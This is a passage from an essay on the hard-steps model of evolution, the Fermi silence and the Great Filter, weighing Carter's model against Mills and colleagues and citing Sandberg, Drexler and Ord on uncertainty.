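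In Carter's model, if a species must pass *n* very improbable steps, its chance of having passed them all by time *t* rises in proportion to *tⁿ*. On the few planets where all the steps are completed while the planet is habitable, the last one comes on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period. With one step, that is halfway, as Carter observed. In more recent models, the Earth's plants or whole biosphere last only another 1 to 1.9 billion years, so humans arrived 70 to 80% of the way through, which would fit two to four steps.

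Mills and colleagues reject the assumption that the timescale of evolution is independent of the planet's. Animals need oxygen, for example, and for most of the Earth's history there was too little of it. On this view, each evolutionary step may have happened fairly soon after conditions allowed, and humans evolved late because the Earth became habitable for them late. A step that seems to have happened only once need not have been improbable, because other lineages may have made the same step and died out. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved Carter's model, but their alternative can be tested against the geological record.

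Uncertainty about these steps weakens the puzzle, as Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed in a 2018 paper. If nine conditions must all hold for life to arise around a star, and each has a one-in-ten chance, then about 100 of 100 billion stars should have life, and an empty galaxy would be extremely unlikely. But if we know only that each chance lies between zero and one in five, the average is still 100, yet the probability of an empty galaxy is about 21%. Real uncertainty about the origin of life is far greater, so an empty galaxy may need no special explanation.

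The silence therefore bears on Price's word "cosmic" in opposite ways, depending on how common species like ours are. If Mills and colleagues are right that they are fairly common, the lack of visible engineering suggests that most of them fail to spread, or spread discreetly. If Carter is right that they are rare, we should expect silence, and it leaves open whether intelligence from Earth could fill the galaxy. A change here would then matter more, because nobody else nearby could make up for our failure.

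### One planet's history

Dick, Rees and Sutton all describe a movement from simple things towards intelligence and then beyond biology. This movement need not be a law. Szathmáry mentions a way for complexity to rise without any tendency to do so. If each person in a crowd beside a wall keeps taking a step at random, towards the wall or away from it, the crowd's average distance from the wall grows because nobody can pass through it, and the farthest person gets farther away. Life started near the minimum complexity a living thing can have, so some lineages would have become more complex even if nothing had pushed them to, while most stayed near the minimum, as bacteria have.

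Hindsight adds to the impression that history has a direction. Only a species that can study history will ask where it was heading, and that species will always find that the path led to itself, though one could trace an equally direct path from the first cells to the sonar of bats.

Agüera y Arcas thinks the transitions are coming faster because each produces a better learner, and better learners find the next step more quickly. That may well be true of culture, which changes faster than genes. But the number of transitions also depends on how each writer divides up history. He counts farming, cities and industry as separate transitions, all within about 12,000 years, while anyone dividing up the first two billion years has little evidence beyond chemistry and a few fossils. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of the hard steps on the way to humans. Carter's list originally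 had two entries and the others had between four and ten. Only the origin of life and the arrival of *Homo sapiens* were on all eight.

Evidence of a second, independent history of life would help more than a better list. If traces of ancient life were found on Mars, and that life had started independently of life on Earth, we would know that the origin of life is not especially rare. By Hanson's reasoning, the discovery would also be bad news, because it would rule out one possible filter in our past and make a filter in our future more likely. We would still have only one unfinished example of the step from intelligent animals to intelligent machines.
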